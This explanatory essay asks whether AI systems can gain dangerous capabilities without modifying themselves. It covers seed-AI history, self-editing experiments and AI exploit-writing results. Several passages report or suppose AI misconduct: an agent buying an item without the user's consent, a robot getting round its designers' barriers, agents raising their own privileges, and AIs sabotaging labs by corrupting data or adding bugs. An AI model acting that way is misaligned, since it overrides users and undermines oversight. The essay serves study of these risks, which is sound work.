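# Whether AI systems can gain dangerous capabilities without modifying themselves

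## What counts as self-modification and as a dangerous capability?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system gains a capability when it becomes able to do something it could not do before. Early writers on the dangers of AI often imagined a program that rewrites its own code, gets better at rewriting with each round, and eventually far outstrips the people who built it. Today's AI systems have mostly become more capable by other means. Companies train them, engineers connect them to other software, customers pay for more computing time, and skilled people direct their work. If these means alone could produce a system capable of severe harm, people could not rely on watching for self-modification to warn them of the danger.

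The answer depends a good deal on where one draws the edge of "the system", so the parts come first.

### The parts of an AI system

A product like ChatGPT is built around a model, a neural network made of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine how the model responds to its input. A language model receives and produces text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one.

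Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run vast quantities of text, images or sound through the network, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network would do slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further. They may train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). The weights then normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

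Inference is the use of a trained model. During inference, the model can draw only on what training left in its weights and on its input, which includes the request, any standing instructions from the company, the conversation so far, and sometimes documents. The amount of computation used at this stage, called inference compute, can vary enormously for the same model. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every step uses tokens.

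A model alone only turns input into output. To act, it needs a scaffold, the program around it that prompts it, stores its notes, carries out its calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and decides what happens next. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold is in turn (p, m, T, g), which stand for prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Most of what an engineer can change about an agent in an afternoon is outside the weights. A separate symbol, X, stands for the temporary state of the current task, such as a half-finished plan, which the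 system usually discards when the task ends.

The last part is the access people grant a system, which lies outside the system itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this access into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with them. A system can have either without the other. For example, it may have a working connection to a social media site but no permission to post there.

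### Self-modification in the narrow sense

In the narrow sense, an AI system modifies itself when it changes its own weights or the program that runs it. This definition depends on both what is changed and who changes it.

Training by a developer meets only the condition about what changes. It changes the model's weights, and can turn a network that outputs noise into one that writes working software. But people choose the data, the objective and when to stop, and an algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) likewise says that when the weights of today's language models change, gradient descent produces the update, not the model.

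Changes that another machine makes to a model don't count as self-modification either. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers have also edited weights by hand and had one model edit another's weights.

The definition distinguishes capabilities that a model gained in training from those it gained by modifying itself. A dangerous capability is equally dangerous either way, but where it came from affects what people can do about it. A training run happens in a known place, under people who can halt it and test the result. A system already in use could alter itself after testing had ended.

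*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of self-modification, which was hard to find until recently. A model with 27 billion weights worked on text-based household tasks and, between stretches of work, could read its own record and edit itself. In 1,366 of its 4,418 practice steps, the model had produced no action because it was still reasoning when its reply hit the token limit. It found a direction in its internal activity that separated concise replies from cut-off ones, and wrote a few lines of code that altered one block of its weights along that direction, without gradient descent. It then compared the edited and unedited versions on practice tasks. On tasks kept out of the whole process, completion rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. The model kept an edit from only one of its four editing sessions, and none of the three smaller models tested found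 an edit that held up.

Two other experiments with models of the same size support the same conclusion. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a gain of 6.6 percentage points on unseen problems from a model's own edit. In Zhang and Li's experiment, five rounds of self-editing raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 76.30% to 77.75%. Narrow self-modification is therefore real, but in these experiments it was modest and took place within a procedure that people had designed.

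Other authors draw the line more generously. Ren and colleagues count as self-improvement any lasting change that an agent brings about in itself through its own activity, which takes in saved memories, rewritten prompts and training on material the model generated. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the word self-modification to changes in any component that governs an agent's own learning and decision-making. On the narrow definition, an agent that rewrites the code of its scaffold has modified itself, because the scaffold is part of the program that runs it. An agent that saves a note for later has not, since the note is only more input. A model that writes practice problems on which its developer then trains it is close to the line, but the developer's algorithm makes the change, and that is training. (Recursive self-improvement, a loop in which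 gains in AI capability speed up further gains, has competing definitions of its own, and some of them require no self-modification at all.)

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone, or the system itself, used it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists common examples: knowledge of cyberattack and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. Many of these are dual-use. For example, finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. In one competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Of the listed capabilities, only AI research inherently relates to improving AI systems. The others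 are described by what a system can do to computers, materials and people, regardless of how it gained the ability.

Having an ability is different from being inclined to use it, and both are different from having the access needed to use it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, illustrates these differences. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, was able to produce harmful content but not inclined to. It usually refused requests for such content, but users could get it with the right trick (a "jailbreak"). A system that can browse the web but has no internet connection has the ability without the access. The paper adds a category for what a system can achieve by using the abilities and access it already has. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

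Stix and colleagues recount an incident that illustrates the difference between what an AI system is able to do, what it has the means to do, and what it tends to do. A user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent first. It could complete a purchase and had the means to pay, so the only safeguard left was its trained tendency to ask, which failed.

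The testing group ARC Evals, since renamed METR, wrote an example protocol for judging whether a model could carry out substantial harmful tasks with no human restraining it. A person could steal the model's weights and instruct it to do the damage, so the danger the protocol describes does not require a model that copies itself out of the laboratory or develops harmful goals.

Whether tools can give a system new capabilities depends partly on how "capability" is defined. Sharkey and colleagues define a system's *absolute* capabilities as everything it could do given any hypothetical access. On that definition, a calculator adds no capability to GPT-4 and only lets it use one it already had. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) instead counts abilities that come from outside tools as capabilities in their own right, which it calls "extrinsic". Using only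 the absolute definition, one could deny that tools ever add capabilities, but that would settle much of the question by definition. It is more useful to ask what a system can do with the tools, budget and people available to it, because the harm it can cause depends on that.

### The routes to greater capability

With the parts in place, the ways in which a system can come to do more fall into six rows.

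| Route | What changes | Who changes it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | The developer, through a training algorithm | Yes |
| Learning in use | The model's input: examples, notes, retrieved documents | The user, the scaffold, or the model through its own notes | No |
| Tools and scaffolds | The program around the model and what it can call on | Developers, customers, outside engineers | No |
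| Inference compute | How much work the model does on one task | Whoever sets the budget | No |
| Human action | The goals, judgement, skill and access that people supply | Users and other people | No |
| Self-modification | The weights or the running program | The system itself | Yes, unless only the program changes |

The rows partly overlap, because developers often fine-tune a model briefly so that it handles a new tool well, and this changes its weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques of this sort and found that the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The relative importance of the rows also changes over time. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs, but by early 2026 they were coming increasingly from post-training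 and from extra computing at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

To illustrate the table, suppose a team gives one model with fixed weights an exercise on a small practice network, where it must find the weak point and show that it can be exploited.

As a bare chatbot, the model can only output text. Training taught it a fair amount about how networks fail, so it lists common weaknesses and suggests where to look. It cannot inspect this particular network, and it gets no feedback when a suggestion is wrong.

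The team then adds a command line and a simple scaffold, which runs each command the model writes and feeds the result back into its input. The model now has facts about the network, and when a command fails, it can use the error message to write a better one. This example fits two rows of the table, since the tool supplies the results and the model learns from them during use. If the team also puts a manual for some specialist software into the input, the system may gain an ability that the model lacked. Sharkey and colleagues give almost the same example, with the documentation for a cyberattack program.

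A larger token budget also means the model can abandon a dead end, try something else and check its work, whereas a small budget may run out while it is still on its first idea. This matters more in longer exercises. ARC Evals sorted its tasks by how long they take a person, from about a minute for a quick question to 64–256 hours for a full network attack, and recommended a budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour.

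Finally, an expert works with the model. She recognises which of five leads is worth following, supplies a fact about the network that the model could not have discovered, and stops it when it repeats steps without making progress. Together they may finish a task that neither would have finished alone in the time available.

The weights are identical at every stage, and the system has not changed its own program. Yet someone who tested only the bare chatbot would have recorded a failure, which is why evaluators put so much work into capability elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model can reach. The example shows that capability can rise this way, but not by how much. A model whose training had taught it nothing about computers would do little with a command line, however large its budget.

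An AI system can also act on its own behalf without modifying itself. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate itself more computing resources or raise its own privileges. This might be alarming, but it changes the agent's access and could leave its weights and program unchanged.

### Two questions to keep apart

"Is self-modification needed?" can mean two things. One question is whether every dangerous capability requires it. A single clear case of a system gaining a seriously harmful ability entirely through the other five routes would show that the answer is no. The other question is whether the most extreme capabilities require it, meaning those that would let a system permanently escape human control or end human life. No system has done either, so the argument has to rest on how far the other routes can go, separately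 and together.

Self-modification could be unnecessary for a devastating cyberattack and still necessary for something worse. So when a chatbot with a command line breaks into a computer, that doesn't show that self-modification is irrelevant to danger, as some people conclude. Others argue that systems that don't improve themselves are safe because a vastly superhuman intelligence could arise only through self-improvement, but even if that premise is true, such systems could still do serious harm. Self-modification could also be unnecessary for both outcomes and still be a reason to worry, because it could make the worse one arrive much sooner.

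## Why did early arguments about AI danger stress self-modification?

The idea that machines might improve machines until they surpassed people is almost as old as the electronic computer. At first, writers mostly imagined machines designing other machines. Self-modification became central later. Writers first proposed it as a way to build AI, then came to see it as a reason to fear AI.

### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

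In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed a mechanism. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more again. People would train it by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had, which Good guessed would happen in 1978.

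Self-modification appears in this chapter only as the answer to a problem of motivation. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. People could get around this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

The better-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In this account, people build the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good expected to use vast artificial neural circuitry. By definition, it is already far beyond any human before the explosion starts. It then designs other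 machines, and Good does not say that it rewrites itself.

Good also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He said it would be the "last invention" that people need ever make, provided that it was docile. Later quotations often leave out this condition, though Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Later summaries also changed the mechanism. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes Good as proposing machines that would "make themselves smarter".

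Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to put self-rewriting at the centre of early arguments about AI danger. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) says that he invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not worried about such a system becoming humanity's enemy. His aim was to reach greater-than-human intelligence through self-rewriting.

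Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) explains why self-modification looked like a sensible way to build an AI. Evolution produced most of the brain's machinery before general intelligence existed, so intelligence could not help build it. An AI project could instead begin with a crude but complete mind and use it to help build the rest. This seed would be small compared with what it grew into, but Yudkowsky warned that "primitive" did not mean simple in design. He doubted that neural networks alone would be enough. People could train them on problems where small steps led towards a solution, but he did not think this amounted to general intelligence. If people could neither train a mind nor write a finished one by hand, a program that took over its own design was an obvious alternative.

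### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the idea with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a rise in capability that is fast, taking weeks or hours, and local, happening in one system while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was.

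He illustrated the loop with two programming tasks. An AI that writes a chess program ends up no more capable than before. But if it writes a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories, it can install the new version in its own code and do every later task better, including finding more improvements.

Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. If capability *y* rises at a constant rate *c*, then d*y*/d*t* = *c* and growth is linear. If the gains add to the rate of gain, then d*y*/d*t* = *ky* and growth is exponential. He did not think so simple an equation could describe a real AI, but he used it to explain why past trends might not continue once an AI's gains increased its rate of improvement.

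Yudkowsky also thought that self-improvement could stall. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed and then never improve again. EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped making progress. He expected self-improving AI either to stall like this or to accelerate sharply, since steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

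Hanson's main objection was to the word "local". He expected AI to speed up growth enormously, with the world economy doubling in anywhere from a month to a year, but he thought the improvements would come from many firms and spread among them. He asked readers whether they would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps a set of mutually improving tools to itself until it is ready to take over the world. In a later passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson found it hard to believe that one small AI team could become better at innovation or theft than everyone else put together, when everyone else, including other AIs, was working on the same things. This objection doesn't depend on whether an AI can rewrite itself, because even if many AIs could, each might gain only a small lead.

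Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the dispute as a question about returns, or how much intelligence an AI gains when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not emerged late, the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

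This example separates how much each round of improvement adds from how long it takes. Editing a running program might take minutes, while training a new model takes weeks or months and building a chip factory takes years. Self-modification could therefore greatly affect the speed of improvement even if it didn't change how far improvement could eventually go.

The paper also describes a case in which the loop stalls. Suppose that work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), and the AI adds each improvement to its next effort. With natural logarithms and 1,000 units of work, the improvement is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the improvement to 6.915, and the next round adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky argued that human evolution is evidence against such steep diminishing returns, because our brains are only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build. However, an AI's search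 for better software might go differently from evolution's search for better brains.

Even in this paper, Yudkowsky mentions ways an AI might grow besides rewriting its own software, such as buying or stealing access to far more hardware.

### The argument as numbered premises

Combining Good's explosion with Yudkowsky's seed AI gives an argument of roughly this form:

1. People can build an AI at least as good as they are at designing AI.
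2. Such an AI can work out how to make an AI more capable than itself.
3. It applies the improvement to itself, by rewriting its own code.
4. Each improvement helps with the next, by enough that progress does not peter out.
5. The rounds are so quick, and so confined to one system, that neither people nor rival AIs keep up.
6. The resulting system's goals conflict with human welfare, and people cannot restrain it.

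The conclusion is that a single AI soon becomes able to cause a catastrophe and does so.

Only premise 3 concerns self-modification. If the AI instead designs a separate successor, which designs another, the conclusion still follows from the remaining premises. The philosopher David Chalmers states the argument this way in *The Singularity*, where each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. The difference between self-modification and building a successor is partly one of wording, because after enough rounds of rewriting, a seed AI might contain almost none of its original code.

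Dropping self-modification weakens the claim about speed, because a successor that needs its own training run gives people time to notice and rivals time to catch up. Someone who expects a takeover within days therefore needs premise 3 much more than someone who expects one within a few years.

The argument's weakest steps concern whether improvement would continue. J. S. Hall points out that if humans can build an AI equal to themselves, it follows that this AI could build another equal, but not that either could improve without limit. If a 10% gain in the designer's intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next design, then 2.5%, and so on, the whole series would add little more than 20%. This objection applies equally to an AI that rewrites itself and to one that builds successors.

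The weaker claim that AI could do severe harm does not require an intelligence explosion. Good's first ultraintelligent machine could do such harm as soon as people switched it on.

### Was self-improvement ever the main point?

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the old emphasis on self-improvement against critics who thought it showed poor judgement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, they argued that it answered views common around 2008. Many people then thought that AI could not exceed humans by much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computer chips to keep improving at their familiar pace even after AIs had joined the research. Hanson, in their telling, thought that human power came from shared culture and that a superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity. Self-improvement was a cautious reply to all of them, because a very capable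 AI could at least work on AI. On this account, the main claim was that AI would far surpass humans, and a self-improving "seed AI" was only one way this might happen.

Soares and Bensinger also accept that AI might become dangerous before it can improve itself. An AI with a messy internal structure might not understand its own workings well enough to improve them, yet still be able to invent nanotechnology that could kill everyone. They say the main thing they learned from the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way" to very powerful AI before it does much self-improvement. They still think self-improvement could be important early on and would make a system harder to control.

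Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed the best human players of board games by playing against itself. It is a good example of an AI exceeding human ability without modifying itself, because a training algorithm written by people adjusted its weights. But board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. Success at them is weak evidence of how quickly an AI could surpass people at science or strategy.

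A commenter disputes the post's version of history and says the Singularity Institute did intend to build a seed AI, citing its website from around 2006. In 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". An encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum also lists the institute among organisations pursuing a seed AI.

The reply is right about the history. Yudkowsky's 1999 message describes a plan for building something, and Soares and Bensinger themselves say that seed AI was his top guess before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to succeed. But the institute could have been wrong about the route to powerful AI and still right that such AI would be dangerous, so the mistake counts more against its forecasting than against its warning. As late as January 2015, Soares gave deep learning only a 10–40% chance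 of leading all the way to human-level general AI.

### Forbidding self-modification

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that trying to make an AI safe by preventing it from modifying itself would fail. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a conference talk, begins with a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions best serve its goal. Improving its own software would help it win every future game, so it has a strong reason to do so. If its designers hide its machine code, it treats the barrier as another problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build "proxy agents" to carry out the improved computations. It might also add an interpreted layer, a new program running on top of the old one, and change only that.

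In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly argued in a short post, *Self-improvement without self-modification*, that an AI could create sub-agents (separate systems that work for it) or change only part of itself, without having access to its whole code. Creating a sub-agent leaves the original system unchanged, so it is not self-modification in the narrow sense. Changing part of the system is self-modification, but a safeguard that protected only the core program would miss it.

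Both arguments show that a ban on self-modification would leave other ways to gain capability, but not that these would be easy to use. An AI would still have to create a sub-agent more capable than itself, and if that takes a large training run, people can still control the chips. Omohundro's robot can also already plan around its designers, find flaws in a computer's defences and write advanced software, so people would have good reason to fear it even if it never improved.

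### Does seed AI fit deep learning?

Omohundro said that his argument applied to any architecture, including neural networks. The argument about seed AI is harder to apply to them. Even GreaterWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry written largely from Yudkowsky's point of view, says that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because nobody designed them for it.

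In April 2023 a pseudonymous writer called DragonGod, who claimed no technical expertise in machine learning, developed this into a general challenge. A seed AI would find flaws in its code and quickly fix them. But a deep learning model's abilities lie in billions or trillions of weights, which training found by a kind of search. No engineer arranged these weights into parts with known purposes, so a model that inspected them would struggle to recognise and repair a flaw. It could help train a successor instead, but each training run costs between tens of millions and billions of dollars, which limits how quickly this cycle can repeat. DragonGod concluded that people who had expected an intelligence explosion because of seed AI should now consider one much less likely.

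One answer is that weights are more like compiled code, the machine-readable output that programmers rarely edit by hand, than like source code. The source code of a deep learning system is the training program and the description of the network, which are short and readable, and an AI could improve both. DragonGod doubted that there was much to gain from this. AI systems now do some AI research, so people can measure the gain.

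An AI can also extend its abilities by making tools. People are very bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, but they have written programs that solve them far faster. DragonGod accepted that AI could go well beyond human ability in such ways and disputed only how quickly it would happen, because on many problems each further step takes much more computing than the one before.

A model could also edit its weights directly. DragonGod thought it fanciful that a model could predict useful changes without measuring their effects. The self-editing model that Fan and colleagues studied fits this view quite well, because it improved itself only by testing its edits. The original idea of seed AI still seems to describe deep learning poorly, but calling it impossible is now too strong.

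The cost of testing new designs remains the best argument against a sudden intelligence explosion. One estimate from the same period was that testing a single new design for a general AI would take a training run costing at least $2 million, and that a proper search might need several thousand runs, for a total of billions of dollars. A system could avoid much of this cost by testing ideas on small models, but only if the results also held for large ones.

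None of this makes deep learning safe. DragonGod expected AI to be able to threaten human existence well before it could redesign its own mind. If so, self-modification would come too late to serve as a warning.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Most of these arguments assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that it would usually have good reason not to. He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that makes it for the same reasons it threatens people: it may have different goals and be better at achieving them.

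His example is an AI that people train to make paper clips. Training rewards it for each clip, but it comes to value bending metal, because that is how it earned the rewards. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it is a disaster for the first AI, which now has a stronger rival for the same metal. Copying the reward did not help, because the first AI did not value the reward itself.

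Real systems have learned the wrong goal in a similar way. In one experiment Salib describes, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Salib then considers three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and making an improved AI share one's goals (alignment). An AI could gain these in any of six orders. He thinks it would most likely recognise the risk first, since most people can understand it, while very few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

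This is a fuller version of Good's worry about the selfish machine, and Good's solution still partly works. Salib accepts that an AI could run on faster hardware at relatively low risk, though he thinks a large increase in speed might itself change the AI's goals. Exact copies would keep the original's goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy would compete with the original. Omohundro had also expected AIs to be careful about changing themselves. He thought they would write out their goals explicitly and protect them, which is much harder for a system whose goals are spread across billions of weights that no one can read.

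Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that has stable goals of its own and makes a large change it cannot test or undo. A system without such goals has nothing to protect and may improve AI simply because its developers ask it to. Salib acknowledges that people could use "tool-like" AIs this way and calls it a serious danger, but he does not count it as self-improvement. Small changes are also much less risky for an AI than replacing itself, particularly if it can test and reverse each one.

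Refusing to improve itself would not protect an AI for long either if people built its successor anyway. Salib suggests that AIs might work together to stop researchers from doing so, by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. But an AI that could secretly sabotage the world's leading laboratories would already have a dangerous capability, so the plateau he predicts would be much less reassuring if it depended on such sabotage.

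Salib himself says that self-improvement is "not a necessary condition for doom". He has strong grounds for this when the harm is severe but short of extinction, because he lists hacking, deception, control of weapons, and human use of AI for biological or chemical attacks, none of which requires a system that has improved itself. For superintelligence, he says only that humans might create it without any help from AI, and he does not show that they could. Even if people could not create it alone, they might do so by using each generation of AI to help design and train the next, without any system modifying itself.

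## Can training produce dangerous skills nobody aimed for?

People already make AI more capable by training one generation after another, regardless of what the AIs might want. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they can't fully predict or control which skills a training run will produce. Training strengthens whatever helps with the training tasks, and much of what helps with ordinary programming also helps with breaking into computers.

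### How training changes the weights

In pre-training, a model predicts the next token in a text, over and over. Suppose the text is a programmer's note: "This buffer holds 64 bytes and the function copies 80, so the program will crash." Before seeing the last word, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave "crash" a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 if it gave 50%.

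Gradient descent then moves each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the penalty *L*:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the penalty changes as the weight grows, and *η* sets the size of the step. Developers average the penalty over a large batch of text before each step, and a full run covers trillions of tokens.

The formula has no term for any particular skill. Memorising the note about the buffer would lower the penalty on that one sentence, but learning a general way to compare the size of data with the space available would also lower it on thousands of other texts, including textbooks, bug reports and hackers' accounts of their own attacks. Because the text is vast and the number of weights is limited, training tends to favour methods that work on many texts.

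Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them. Suppose a developer asks the model to fix a faulty program, and the reward is 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, the algorithm then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

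The reward applies to the whole attempt. If the model succeeded because it read an error log closely and tested its guess before editing anything, training strengthens both habits, although the developer only asked for a working program. But if all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them, so reinforcement learning can only build on what the model already sometimes does successfully.

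### Why the skills carry over to attacks

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a working method of using that weakness to make the software do something forbidden. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability that shows how much the work of attackers and defenders has in common. The paper appeared on 7 April 2026, the same day the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model.

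The model found the flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The highest number the table can hold is 65,535, which FFmpeg also uses to mean "no owner yet". The slice counter can go much higher, but this causes no trouble in real video, which has only a handful of slices per frame. In a frame with 65,536 slices, however, one slice is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg treats that number as the "no owner yet" marker and then writes outside the memory it should be using.

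Programmers and automated tests had missed this FFmpeg bug for 16 years. Finding it requires reading the code closely, suspecting a problem at the limit, and running an experiment to check. Anyone who wanted to fix the bug would need to do the same work, so a developer who trains a model to find and fix bugs is also training most of the skills an attacker needs at this stage.

Exploiting a flaw is a further step. Carlini and colleagues thought this one would be hard to turn into a useful attack because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes. A full exploit may have to combine several such small effects to make the target run the attacker's own program. Writing an exploit is also a kind of programming, with a debugger and many failed attempts, but ordinary software work offers much less practice at it.

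### The jump in Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but when researchers asked it to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

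The 181 Firefox exploits are better evidence of how reliably Mythos Preview could produce a working exploit than of how many different bugs it could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a formal version of the test, with 250 attempts and without some of the browser's outer defences. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. When the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In total, it could use four distinct bugs to run its own code, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

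Tests built by outside academics gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. With two hours per task and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. On another test, ExploitBench, the defences stayed on. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code through 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while no other model did so with the same scaffold.

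Both Claude models used the same tools in these comparisons, so the difference between them must lie mostly in their weights, which people set through training. The training data included some text generated by other models, but a developer still did the training. Anthropic also investigated whether AI assistance explained the wider rise in the model's abilities. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, with little help from the models available at the time. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research.

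### By-product or target?

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They say the skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

A rival conjecture is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on hacking tasks, perhaps for the first time. Hacking suits this kind of training unusually well, because free software offers plenty of targets and checking whether an attack worked, which a program can do, is far easier than devising one. Anthropic had also already built isolated practice environments for training on software engineering. The gains were enormous in hacking, large in programming and smaller in most other areas, which fits the conjecture because a sharp rise in one skill often means that a developer has worked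 on it.

The two accounts overlap. Even direct training would have needed a model good enough at software to succeed occasionally, since otherwise there would have been nothing to reward. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out training in related skills. A company could train a model to find and repair security flaws, never reward it for an attack, and truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits.

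A list of the training tasks would show whether they included security tasks. To measure how much those tasks mattered, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same pre-trained model, one with security tasks and one without, and compare them. An easier test would use checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Anthropic's account would be more plausible if the ability to write exploits rose steadily alongside general programming skill, and the conjecture would be more plausible if that ability rose sharply during a stretch of training on security tasks. The system card describes the training only in outline, as pre-training on a proprietary mix of data followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning".

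Later models give some indirect evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and made the same model, with extra safeguards, available to everyone as Claude Fable 5. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that came in July, is more informative. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had not specifically trained it for hacking, and that it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of other abilities.

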